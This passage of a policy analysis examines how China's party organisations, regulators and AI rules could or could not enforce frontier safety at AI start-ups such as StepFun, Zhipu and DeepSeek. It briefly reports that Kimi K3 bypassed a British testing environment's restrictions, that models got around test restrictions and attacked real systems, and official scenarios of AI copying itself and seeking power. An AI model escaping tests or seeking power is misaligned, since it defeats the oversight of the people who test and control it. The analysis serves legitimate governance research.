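Training a large AI model is harder to hide than He's experiment was, because it takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a budget that senior managers have to approve. A university party committee would probably hear about it. But a researcher with a small team and rented chips could download an existing model and remove its safeguards, and SUSTech's party committee would have no more reason to notice that than it had to notice the forged ethics form.

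## StepFun, DeepSeek and Zhipu: the party's reach into AI start-ups

Several of China's leading AI models come from young companies. StepFun, in Shanghai, and DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, both started in 2023. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. There is little public information about party organisations in these firms. Xinhua has described an employee who oversees party affairs at StepFun, but there is no widely known report of a party secretary, branch or committee at Zhipu or DeepSeek.

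A party organisation requires only three members, so these firms are unlikely to have none. *中国共产党支部工作条例（试行）* (2018) ("Trial regulations on the work of party branches") normally limits a branch to 50 members. Zhipu had nearly 1,000 employees in June 2026. If 4% of them were party members, as at NetEase, it would have about 40, few enough for one branch. At CVTE's share of 28%, it would have about 280 and need several branches, probably under a committee. But the party's leaders conceded in their October 2026 resolution that coverage of emerging fields is weak, so the three-member rule doesn't prove that a branch exists or meets.

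More is public about the other ways in which the party and the state can influence the three companies:

| | StepFun | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | An employee oversees party affairs; no branch or committee on public record | No widely known report | No widely known report |
| State investors | A Shanghai city investment company and Hong Kong's government investor | Two Hangzhou funds | None in the 2023 registration details |
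| Local government | Shanghai's party secretary promoted the city's AI firms until his fall in November 2026 | Joint projects with a Hangzhou city company | Policy support from the province, city and district |
| Central agencies | Review of investments with links to the fallen secretary | Oversight of its Hong Kong listing | Travel approval for top staff; an inquiry by the Cyberspace Administration |

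### The party centre in Shanghai's AI Tower

StepFun's offices are in the AI Tower, a skyscraper in Shanghai's West Bund area where nearly 3,000 researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs work. The building contains a 2,200-square-metre "Party and public service center". Xinhua's *The Party in action* (2026) describes young engineers going there after work for yoga classes, a lounge with resident cats and games of Chinese chess against a robot.

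Ms. Cui, who oversees party affairs at StepFun, first assumed that the centre was only for meetings and paperwork, but then found that its staff also helped with practical problems. When StepFun employees complained about parking fees and meal prices, the centre arranged discounts with property managers and service providers. The centre and a nearby AI incubator also offer free temporary office space to start-ups waiting for permanent premises.

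This account comes from an article by Xinhua, the state news agency, about local party networks that "get things done", and it probably makes the centre look more useful than it is. Even so, the article gives no example of the centre advising a company on a product. The omission is only weak evidence that the centre has no such influence. Party officials might have wanted Xinhua to publicise that influence, but the article was in English, and foreign readers might find party influence over AI models alarming.

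The centre serves dozens of companies and is part of a city-wide effort to bring party services into office towers. It is not StepFun's own party organisation. Xinhua does not mention a branch or committee at StepFun, or what else Cui does there. She could be the secretary of an active branch, or an administrator who handles membership records alongside other work.

Wu Hansheng, the first head of the Central Social Work Department, wants party officials to offer technology companies help such as discounts and office space. This could give officials useful contacts, and they might learn early which start-ups were growing quickly. But to find out whether StepFun had tested a model for dangerous abilities, they would have to question its researchers and know what to ask.

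### StepFun and the fall of Chen Jining

On 24 November 2026 the party's discipline commission announced that it was investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Soon afterwards StepFun and Infinigence AI, a start-up that supplies computing power to AI developers, paused their plans to list in Hong Kong. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported these details, citing Reuters, in *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) ("After Chen Jining's fall, StepFun and Infinigence reportedly pause Hong Kong listings").

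Chen, a former president of Tsinghua University, took charge of Shanghai in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He helped start-ups founded by Tsinghua graduates so much that local investors called him "President Chen". One of Reuters' sources said almost every AI company in the city had sought his support, either for an introduction to investors or for a chance to show its technology at industry events.

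Much of the city's money came through Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan (over $40 billion) in August 2026. StepFun is one of its investments. China's securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion fund in the same group. Mainland companies must file with the regulator before they list in Hong Kong. Reuters' sources did not accuse either start-up of wrongdoing.

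StepFun also has backers outside Shanghai's government. According to Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, they include Tencent and the Hong Kong government's investment company, which joined in a funding round of nearly $2.5 billion in May 2026. This money does not protect StepFun from the regulator's review, because its Hong Kong listing still depends on Beijing.

Chen's fall is the clearest known case of party power affecting StepFun, and no party organisation inside the company needed to act. Two private firms changed their plans within days of the party putting Chen under investigation. But the episode is better evidence that start-ups depend on powerful patrons than that a patron could make them follow a rule. Chen's influence rested largely on favours. A local leader could make such favours conditional on safety tests, but would also want the city's AI companies to grow faster than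 those elsewhere.

The state may have further influence over StepFun through its chairman, Yin Qi, who took the post in January 2026. Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, a Chongqing company that is moving into smart cars. A fund backed by both Chongqing's city government and the carmaker Geely controls Qianli, so officials in Chongqing have some say over his job there.

### Zhipu: a Tsinghua laboratory with money from Hangzhou

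Zhipu's founders built the company on research by Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Caixin's *智谱三杰* (2026) ("Zhipu's three leaders") reports that chief scientist Tang Jie, chief executive Zhang Peng and chairman Liu Debing all have ties to the university.

Tsinghua's party committee has authority over research at the university, but not at a separate company that uses the university's technology. It could still influence such a company through a founder who kept a professorship, or through any shares the university held. But it could not order Zhipu to delay a model the way it could order a Tsinghua laboratory to stop an experiment.

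Hangzhou invested in early 2025, when Chinese AI start-ups were short of money and DeepSeek was attracting most of the attention. A city investment fund and Shangcheng Capital, which belongs to one of the city's districts, joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan. Zhipu in turn set up a regional headquarters in the district. According to the Hangzhou newspaper *Dushi Kuaibao* in *一家企业带动十余家伙伴落子* (2026) ("One company brings in more than ten partners"), the funds had three reasons for choosing Zhipu:

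- its team came from Tsinghua and could keep recruiting there;
- it had full control of its own base model, which was improving quickly;
- it had begun to earn money, and revenue from paid access to its models rose 30% after the Spring Festival of 2025.

None of the reasons concerns safety, and the article mentions no veto, board seat or condition about party work. The funds may have rights that are not public, since a local newspaper celebrating a good investment would not necessarily print such terms. But there is no sign of anything like the golden share in ByteDance's subsidiary. Hangzhou's funds seem to have wanted a valuable company and the suppliers that would follow it to the city.

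More than ten related firms moved to the district, and on 22 June 2026 Zhipu's market value passed HK$1.3 trillion (about $165 billion), less than six months after it listed in Hong Kong. These gains give the city a reason to oppose delaying a model's release. If testing showed that a model was dangerous, Zhipu's state investors, like its founders, could lose money by holding it back.

The city is also a customer. Hangzhou's urban construction group and Zhipu have developed AI systems that count bus passengers, predict floods, inspect roads and schedule rubbish collection. A city company could refuse to use a flood-warning system until it had passed a test. But Zhipu's orders in all of Zhejiang province came to only tens of millions of yuan in a little over a year, so losing them would hardly threaten a company its size. Testers of the flood system would also learn little about how much the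 underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). "JSC" stands for joint stock company, a mainland legal form, so the article on party organisations in China's Company Law covers the listed company itself, which is not true of NetEase's parent.

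Hong Kong-listed companies must publish their articles of association, so any party clause in Zhipu's would be public. A sentence copied from the Company Law would add almost nothing to existing law, but a clause like China Telecom's would require the company to hear the party organisation's views before making major decisions.

### DeepSeek's links with officials

DeepSeek registered in Hangzhou in July 2023. The next month its registered investor became a partnership called Ningbo Chengen, according to Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile based on Chinese company records. At that stage DeepSeek had no state fund as an investor that could put a director on its board, although its ownership may have changed since.

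DeepSeek had other links with the state before it became famous. In 2023 its Beijing subsidiary was among 30 "main drafting units" for a national plan on data security standards, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. In January 2025 its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at an expert forum held by the State Council, China's cabinet. A company that helps draft standards learns early what regulators want and can steer them towards rules it can easily meet.

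The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* attributes much of the success of DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou start-ups to the many years of support that the provincial, city and district governments gave local technology companies. Since 2019 Zhejiang has also had a "chain leader" system, in which senior officials work closely with the heads of industry associations to coordinate a whole supply chain. The foundation regards this as an extension of party-state control. The system gives officials regular contact with an industry, but that is much less than the power to approve a company's products.

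DeepSeek may have kept some distance from local leaders. In February 2025 Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, held a meeting on technology policy with Alibaba Cloud, the robot maker Unitree and other local firms. DeepSeek did not attend. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), Trivium China considers it more likely that the company declined than that officials forgot to invite it. This is a guess, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may have been busy. If it is right, a nationally famous founder could skip a meeting with the most powerful official in the province, though refusing a direct order would be much more dangerous.

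### Travel limits on AI staff and their families

Central agencies have given orders that apply to individual employees of private AI companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave China. Earlier travel limits had mostly applied to executives of state firms, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

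In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, including founders of well-known start-ups. These relatives now need approval even for a short trip abroad. In a summary for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) ("Afraid they will all run to America?"), Huang Xinhui notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether every restricted specialist's family faces the same rule. The authorities plan to add more people over time.

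The legal basis for these travel restrictions is uncertain. State Council rules on entering and leaving China took effect on 15 September 2026. Huang says they let officials stop citizens from leaving if their breaches of export-control or technology-transfer rules may endanger industrial or technological security. That does not clearly cover an engineer who has broken no rules, let alone the engineer's children. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* ("Ever wider controls: families of China's AI and chip talent reportedly need approval even for short trips"), reads the rules more broadly, as allowing officials to restrict anyone who might endanger that security.

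The limits are meant to stop knowledge from leaking abroad, not to make models safe. Still, they are good evidence of how far Beijing can reach into a private laboratory, because officials have identified people whose work they consider important and told them what they may not do. A company's party secretary might have helped draw up the lists, but there is no public evidence of this, and a government department could get the names from the company itself.

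Travel limits are also unusually easy to enforce, because a border officer can check whether a traveller has permission without understanding the traveller's work. Checking whether an engineer tested a model honestly requires understanding the engineer's work.

Beijing has been equally direct about investment. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that regulators, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, had recently told several private technology firms to refuse American money unless they had explicit approval. The guidance followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. China's government eventually made Meta undo the deal, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

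### Why a party committee has little hold on a start-up

ByteDance was about five years old before it had a party committee. On the same timetable, StepFun and DeepSeek would still have only party branches. Their youngest employees may also be registered as party members at a university or an earlier employer, in which case the company's branch would have no authority over them.

A party branch has fewer ways to take part in decisions at a small firm. At China Telecom, a plan to train a large model would pass through several formal stages, one of which involves the party committee. In a start-up, the founder and a few senior researchers can make the same decision in an afternoon, and a party secretary who was not one of them might learn of it only after training had begun.

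Party discipline is a weak threat to engineers at private companies, and even weaker to those who have become rich. One estimate in *Dushi Kuaibao* put the wealth of more than half of Zhipu's employees at over 100 million yuan each in June 2026, when the company's shares were near their peak.

Foreign investors and overseas listings can further weaken a committee. Many Chinese start-ups have let foreign funds invest through a Cayman Islands parent company, which China's Company Law does not cover. This obstacle may be shrinking. Reuters reported in April 2026 that StepFun was dismantling its offshore structure to prepare for its Hong Kong listing. That change would leave a mainland company as the parent, as at Zhipu.

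A Hong Kong listing by itself is a smaller obstacle to strengthening the party's role in a company's charter. China Telecom is listed there, and its state parent had enough votes to make that change. Where founders and private investors hold most of the votes, directors would have to persuade them that a stronger party committee was good for the business.

### Whether founders obey without a committee

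Some analysts think the weakness of party organisations in start-ups hardly matters, because founders obey anyway. In *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, Johnson (2025) calls companies like DeepSeek "quasi-private". He argues that because the party treats AI as a strategic national project, these companies must align with its priorities to get finance, contracts and data from the state. State media presented DeepSeek as a model for this kind of support when China adopted its Private Economy Promotion Law in April 2025. A plan from the same year also requires companies that work on major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools.

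Johnson relies largely on laws, plans and official statements, which are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what companies do. The duty to share intellectual property also applies only to firms that join major state projects. But the travel limits, the guidance on American money and StepFun's suspended listing support his main point. A founder who needs a licence, a listing, computing power and permission to travel has strong reasons to do as officials ask, whether or not the company has a party secretary.

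Like China Telecom, these start-ups are more likely to obey orders that officials can easily check, such as a ban on American investors, than a duty to test models honestly. The promise of state support could even encourage founders to hide bad results so that they remain national champions.

A recent inquiry suggests that dependence on the state may not prevent hidden misconduct. In September 2026 Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, over suspected transfers of user queries involving Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The inquiry may clear both firms. If it does not, they will have risked Beijing's goodwill, which they have strong reasons to keep, because they expected their conduct to go unnoticed.

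## China's existing AI rules: who sets them and who enforces them

The Cyberspace Administration, which opened the inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also decides which chatbots companies may offer to the Chinese public. It works from a collection of regulations and technical standards, because China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, as Caixin reported. These matter most for a chatbot:

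| Rule or standard | In force since | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Filing of algorithms that can influence public opinion |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | 10 January 2023 | Artificially generated text, images, sound and video |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Training data, content, safety assessment and filing |
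| Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | 1 September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 on the basic security of generative AI | 1 November 2025 | Checks on training data and answers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | State support and supervision of AI; higher fines |

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies can in theory ignore. But a chatbot developer needs the regulator's approval, and following the standard is the normal way to get it.

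### A chatbot's path to release

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to offer the public a chatbot based on its own model. It must first meet the training-data rules in the interim measures, which the Cyberspace Administration issued with six other state bodies in July 2023. The start-up must use data from lawful sources and respect copyright and personal information.

The detailed checks first appeared in February 2024, in a technical document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The 2025 standard kept most of them. Before the start-up collects text from a source such as a web forum, it examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal or unhealthy" information, it cannot use that source. After collection, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and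 at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

The start-up next tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", with eight risks that range from subversion and separatism to terrorism, pornography and false information;
- discrimination, with nine risks;
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets, with five;
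- violations of other people's rights, including privacy, with seven;
- wrong or unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice, with two.

Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable for it to pass.

In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics.

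The start-up then submits its safety assessment, keyword list and question bank to the Cyberspace Administration's office in Zhejiang province. Officials review the documents, and can put questions to the model themselves, before passing the case to Beijing. The procedure is formally a filing (备案), but it works much like a licence because the company normally waits for its filing number before launching the chatbot.

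A company that builds an app on another company's filed model registers the app with a local office instead of repeating the whole procedure. In both cases, the app must show which model it uses and the model's filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Announcement on filed generative AI services, September to October 2026"). Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, Yicai reported in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) ("988 generative AI services filed by 30 June"). Companies completed an average of about 64 filings a month over that period. The regulator lists the services that pass but does not say how many fail or withdraw, so the totals are a poor guide to how strict it is.

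Once the chatbot is public, the start-up must label its output. Users must see a notice that a text or picture comes from AI. The file's metadata must carry a hidden label that identifies the provider, so that a social media platform can recognise the content when someone posts it. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report the matter to the authorities.

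### What the filing rules leave out

The duty to file depends on a service's possible effect on public debate, not on how much computing power the company used or what the model can do. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that officials can apply to almost any popular chatbot.

The interim measures exempt a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. This leaves a gap for frontier safety rules, which are meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable systems. A company could train a model that finds security flaws far better than any human, give it to its own engineers and never file it. If the model then escaped from the company's computers, the company might not have broken the filing rules, because they didn't apply.

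Even a filed model is not tested for abilities such as helping someone make a pathogen or breaking out of a test environment, because none of the 31 risks covers them. In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Test questions on subjects such as separatism or trade secrets would not have revealed that ability.

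### Who is answerable inside the firm

When a company carries out its own safety assessment, the 2024 technical document requires at least three people to sign it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment (a top manager or the head of cybersecurity), and the person in charge of its legal part (a top manager or the head of legal affairs). The document does not list the party secretary as a required signatory.

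The Cybersecurity Law requires a company to name someone responsible for cybersecurity, and regulators can fine the "directly responsible" managers and staff as well as the company. A party secretary could be one of these people, as ByteDance's former chief editor Zhang Fuping might have been. But the regulator would punish the secretary for the management job, as it would a manager outside the party.

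None of the AI rules in the table gives a company's party committee a task. The committee does not have to approve the safety assessment, see the test results or report a dangerous model. The amended Cybersecurity Law places all cybersecurity work under the party's leadership, but this is a general principle that creates no duties for party organisations in AI companies.

Officials do not seem to regard this as an omission. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), divides the work among four groups: the government supervises, companies carry the main responsibility, industry associations encourage self-discipline, and the public keeps watch. Zhang wants responsibility for safety assigned to specific posts and stages of work, but gives party committees no part in it. The article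 is opinion, not a rule, but Zhang is a party secretary at the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences and had good reason to mention them.

The party is nevertheless deeply involved in enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration in Beijing is also a party body, and its provincial offices are usually also offices of the provincial party committee. When the Hangzhou start-up files its chatbot, it therefore deals with officials who answer to Zhejiang's party leaders. Those officials can keep the product off the market without help from a party branch inside the company.

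### Penalties and enforcement figures

The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fines for companies that fail to stop prohibited content. If the consequences are especially serious, the authorities can now fine the company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and each directly responsible person up to 1 million yuan. They can also suspend the business, close the app or revoke the company's licence. The fine is trivial for a company of ByteDance's size, and the threat to close an app matters far more.

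Most known penalties against AI services are milder. In 2024, for example, the regulator's office in a district of Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had generated prohibited content, and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days.

National campaigns reach many more companies. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began one against the misuse of AI, including services that had skipped filing, apps that "undressed" people in photographs and unlabelled AI content. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with more than 3,700 accounts. These official figures measure enforcement activity, and a small mini-program counts as one product, just as a leading laboratory's chatbot would.

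Officials summon internet companies to interviews much more often than they formally penalize them. In 2024 the regulator's offices warned or fined 4,046 websites and platforms, just over a third of the number they interviewed. The regulator's totals do not separate AI companies from news sites, shops or games, so they do not show how often it punished an AI developer.

Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, writes that the regulator punished ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI for violating the labelling rules. The claim comes from a small news site, but it fits ByteDance's history, since regulators have usually intervened directly with the company.

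All these cases involve faults an official can find with a phone, such as a missing label, a missing filing number or a forbidden answer. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack would take a lot of computing power and probably a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

### What exists on frontier safety

In a resolution at the Central Committee's third plenum in July 2024, the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. They put this in a passage on public safety, near biosecurity and workplace accidents, and dealt with generative AI separately in a passage on culture and the internet. This suggests they already saw AI safety as more than controlling what chatbots say, although one line in a long resolution is limited evidence of their plans.

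Two months later the cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. According to The Straits Times, it was the first such document to include an explicit scenario for loss of control. In that scenario, future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, which could lead it to compete with humans for control.

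The second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before this happened, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Mills reports a third version, from September 2026, that extends to AI agents and open-source models. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, so companies are not obliged to follow it.

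The 2024 technical document on chatbots similarly warns companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological or chemical weapons. It sets exact pass rates for political content but none for these dangers.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024 Zhipu joined 15 other companies, most of them Western, in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu did not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of commitments through an industry alliance. They promised, among other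 things, to set up safety teams and test their models before release. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but the regulator can't fine it for that.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's voluntary risk framework has the clearest thresholds of any Chinese document on severe risks. The association lets Chinese experts present a common position in talks abroad and can help its members share research, but it has no power to inspect a company or delay a model's release.

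Two measures from 2026 come closer to a binding rule. One is the amended Cybersecurity Law, which now has an article on AI. Under it, the state supports research, data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Xinhua presents this as bringing AI into the legal system for cybersecurity. The article addresses the state and sets no test that developers must pass, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for writing one later.

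In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. These provisions are much closer to frontier safety than a question bank is. But guidelines of this kind normally have no penalties of their own, and it would be hard to prove that a company had not improved enough.

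The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has advocated independent monitors inside AI companies and that China has not proposed them. China's standards do let developers hire outside assessors. There is no publicly known official proposal to have companies' existing party committees do the monitoring instead.

More binding rules may follow. An official of the central planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'"). Several local legislatures are working on AI rules, which Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local trials in AI legislation") describes as preparation for national safety regulation. But the State Council had already put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, so the promise of speed deserves some caution.

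### Chen Yixin's warning and the meaning of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can cover protection against a model escaping human control, a leak of state secrets or a rumour about the leadership. When officials call for AI *anquan*, readers have to check which dangers they list to know what they mean.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave his list on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Caixin gives the article's title as *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* ("Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development"). In the Chinese text, Chen Yixin sets out six risks in this order:

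1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, while Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use export controls and closed technology to hold back others' development.
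5. Opaque algorithms, biased data and automated decisions disrupt social governance, and the law lags behind.
6. AI changes the way countries fight wars.

The six risks do not include a model escaping human control or a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. This is partly because Chen is a security minister, who naturally thinks first of spies and hostile propaganda. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his remedies include an AI security supervision platform, stronger security reviews, better coordination between departments and specific laws on AI. Ministries and lawmakers would do most of this work.

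Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, an official of the Cyberspace Administration, had given a rather different list at a press conference. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("AI faces five main safety risks") reports that the first risk was the unreliability of the technology. The second included "extreme loss of control", and Wang cited recent cases in which models had got around test restrictions and attacked real systems. The other three were dangerous AI agents, misuse, and the technological dominance of certain countries. Under misuse, Wang listed harmful content and warned that AI makes it easier to enter risky fields of biology and genetics.

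Critics of China's approach suspect that its focus on political control leaves little attention for other dangers, and the rules in force support this suspicion. The first group of questions in the question bank concerns core socialist values, and the duty to file depends on influence over public opinion. The regulator also has years of experience in removing forbidden posts. A company with a limited number of testers will assign them to the tests that decide whether it can launch.

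China's top leaders often warn about losing control of AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI must "always remain under human control" and called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials could also use the system that enforces content rules for other purposes, since they already know how to demand a test, set a pass rate and refuse a filing number. They could add dangerous biology to the 31 risks without creating a new agency.

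The critics are right about enforcement so far, but China's leaders probably care more about other dangers than the critics suggest. China has set pass rates and penalties for political content, while it has addressed loss of control only through principles and speeches. This is partly because even researchers abroad have no settled test for whether a model would deceive its developers. But technical difficulty doesn't explain why companies don't even have to report results from the tests that do exist, such as those for whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

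*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark for AI models that may narrow the gap a little. The benchmark addresses data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as facts. These are real, nonpolitical faults, but they are well short of catastrophe.

### Growth as a competing order

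China's leaders want to control AI, but they also want it to spread quickly. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to use the national system for mobilising resources and to put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into six broad areas, from science and industry to public services and government. Unlike any frontier safety rule, the plan has numerical targets of this kind. It aims for devices and agents that use new AI to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

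Regulators share the goal of developing AI. At a conference in November 2025, Wu Dong, the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, said that China would keep giving priority to AI development under its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). The plan also supports regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under lighter rules, and "triggered" regulation, which would presumably apply only once certain conditions are met.

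In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Chen Yixin's article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. Neither formula helps an official decide whether to delay a model by three months for more tests.

Chen's fourth risk, foreign controls on technology, makes the choice even harder. If these controls threaten China's security, then so does falling behind the United States, and a minister can argue for faster development in the name of *anquan* (safety or security). Anyone who wanted to delay a Chinese model would have to show that its dangers outweighed the danger of falling behind.

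The planning agency both promotes and regulates AI. In July 2026 it promised to speed up the AI law while praising new Chinese models with a trillion parameters, according to the technology site ITHome. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said in November that transition periods and guidance would make compliance easier for AI companies, and that different industries would get their own regulatory sandboxes. Wang also wanted developers to voluntarily disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But unless the future law penalizes companies that don't disclose, a company that reports a dangerous test result may release its model later than a less honest competitor.

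## Cybersecurity and workplace accidents: safety duties already placed on party officials

China's AI rules give party committees no task, but the party already holds its officials answerable for other dangers through "responsibility systems". These are rules that name the officials the party will punish if a given kind of harm occurs while they are in charge. Two of these systems could serve as templates for AI safety. One covers cybersecurity and dates from 2017. The other covers workplace accidents, and economists have studied it closely because official statistics include accident deaths.

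### The 2017 cybersecurity measures

The Central Committee's General Office issued its measures on party committees' responsibility for cybersecurity in August 2017, two months after the Cybersecurity Law took effect. The party did not publish them until 2021, as Mai reported soon afterwards in *How Xi Jinping looks to the Communist Party to plug cybersecurity gaps*.

The measures give party committees at every level, and the party groups inside ministries, the main responsibility for cybersecurity in their own region or department. The head of the leadership team, usually the party secretary, is the "first responsible person", and the member who handles cybersecurity is "directly responsible". After a serious incident, the party is supposed to trace the blame upwards, from the staff involved to the person in charge of cybersecurity and, if necessary, to the head. Officials who supervised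 the industry badly can also face punishment.

Six kinds of event trigger this process, and a final clause covers other serious harm:

| Event | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Attackers alter a party or government website, a key news site or a large platform, and political attacks or rumours spread widely | Officials fail to report and deal with it in time |
| An attack takes a key news site, or the website of a city-level or higher authority, offline for more than six hours | Officials fail to deal with it in time |
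| State secrets, personal information on a large scale, or large amounts of national data on geography, population or resources leak | Nothing |
| An attack on critical infrastructure disrupts many people's lives or causes heavy losses | Officials fail to deal with it in time |
| Officials conceal an incident, obstruct an investigation or ignore a warning | For an ignored warning, serious consequences |
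| Officials obstruct the police or state security agencies, or refuse to support them | Nothing |

Political messages come first in the list, as they do in the regulator's test questions for chatbots. The second column has more effect on whether officials report honestly. An official whose website comes under attack can escape blame by reporting the attack and responding quickly, but one who discovers a large leak of personal data already meets the condition for punishment and may be tempted to keep it quiet. Concealment is a separate offence under the measures, but it adds to the official's risk only if someone else discovers the leak.

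The Cyberspace Administration has since tried to encourage reporting. Under rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reports promptly can receive a lighter penalty or none. These rules cover private companies as well as public bodies.

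### From Beijing to a university's computer centre

Each level of the party turns the 2017 measures into rules for the level below. For example, the education ministry's party group wrote its own version, and Jiangsu province added a method for assessing results. Changzhou Vocational Institute of Engineering (2024), a college in Jiangsu, then based its rules on all of these documents, citing them in Article 1. The college adopted its rules almost seven years after the party issued the measures.

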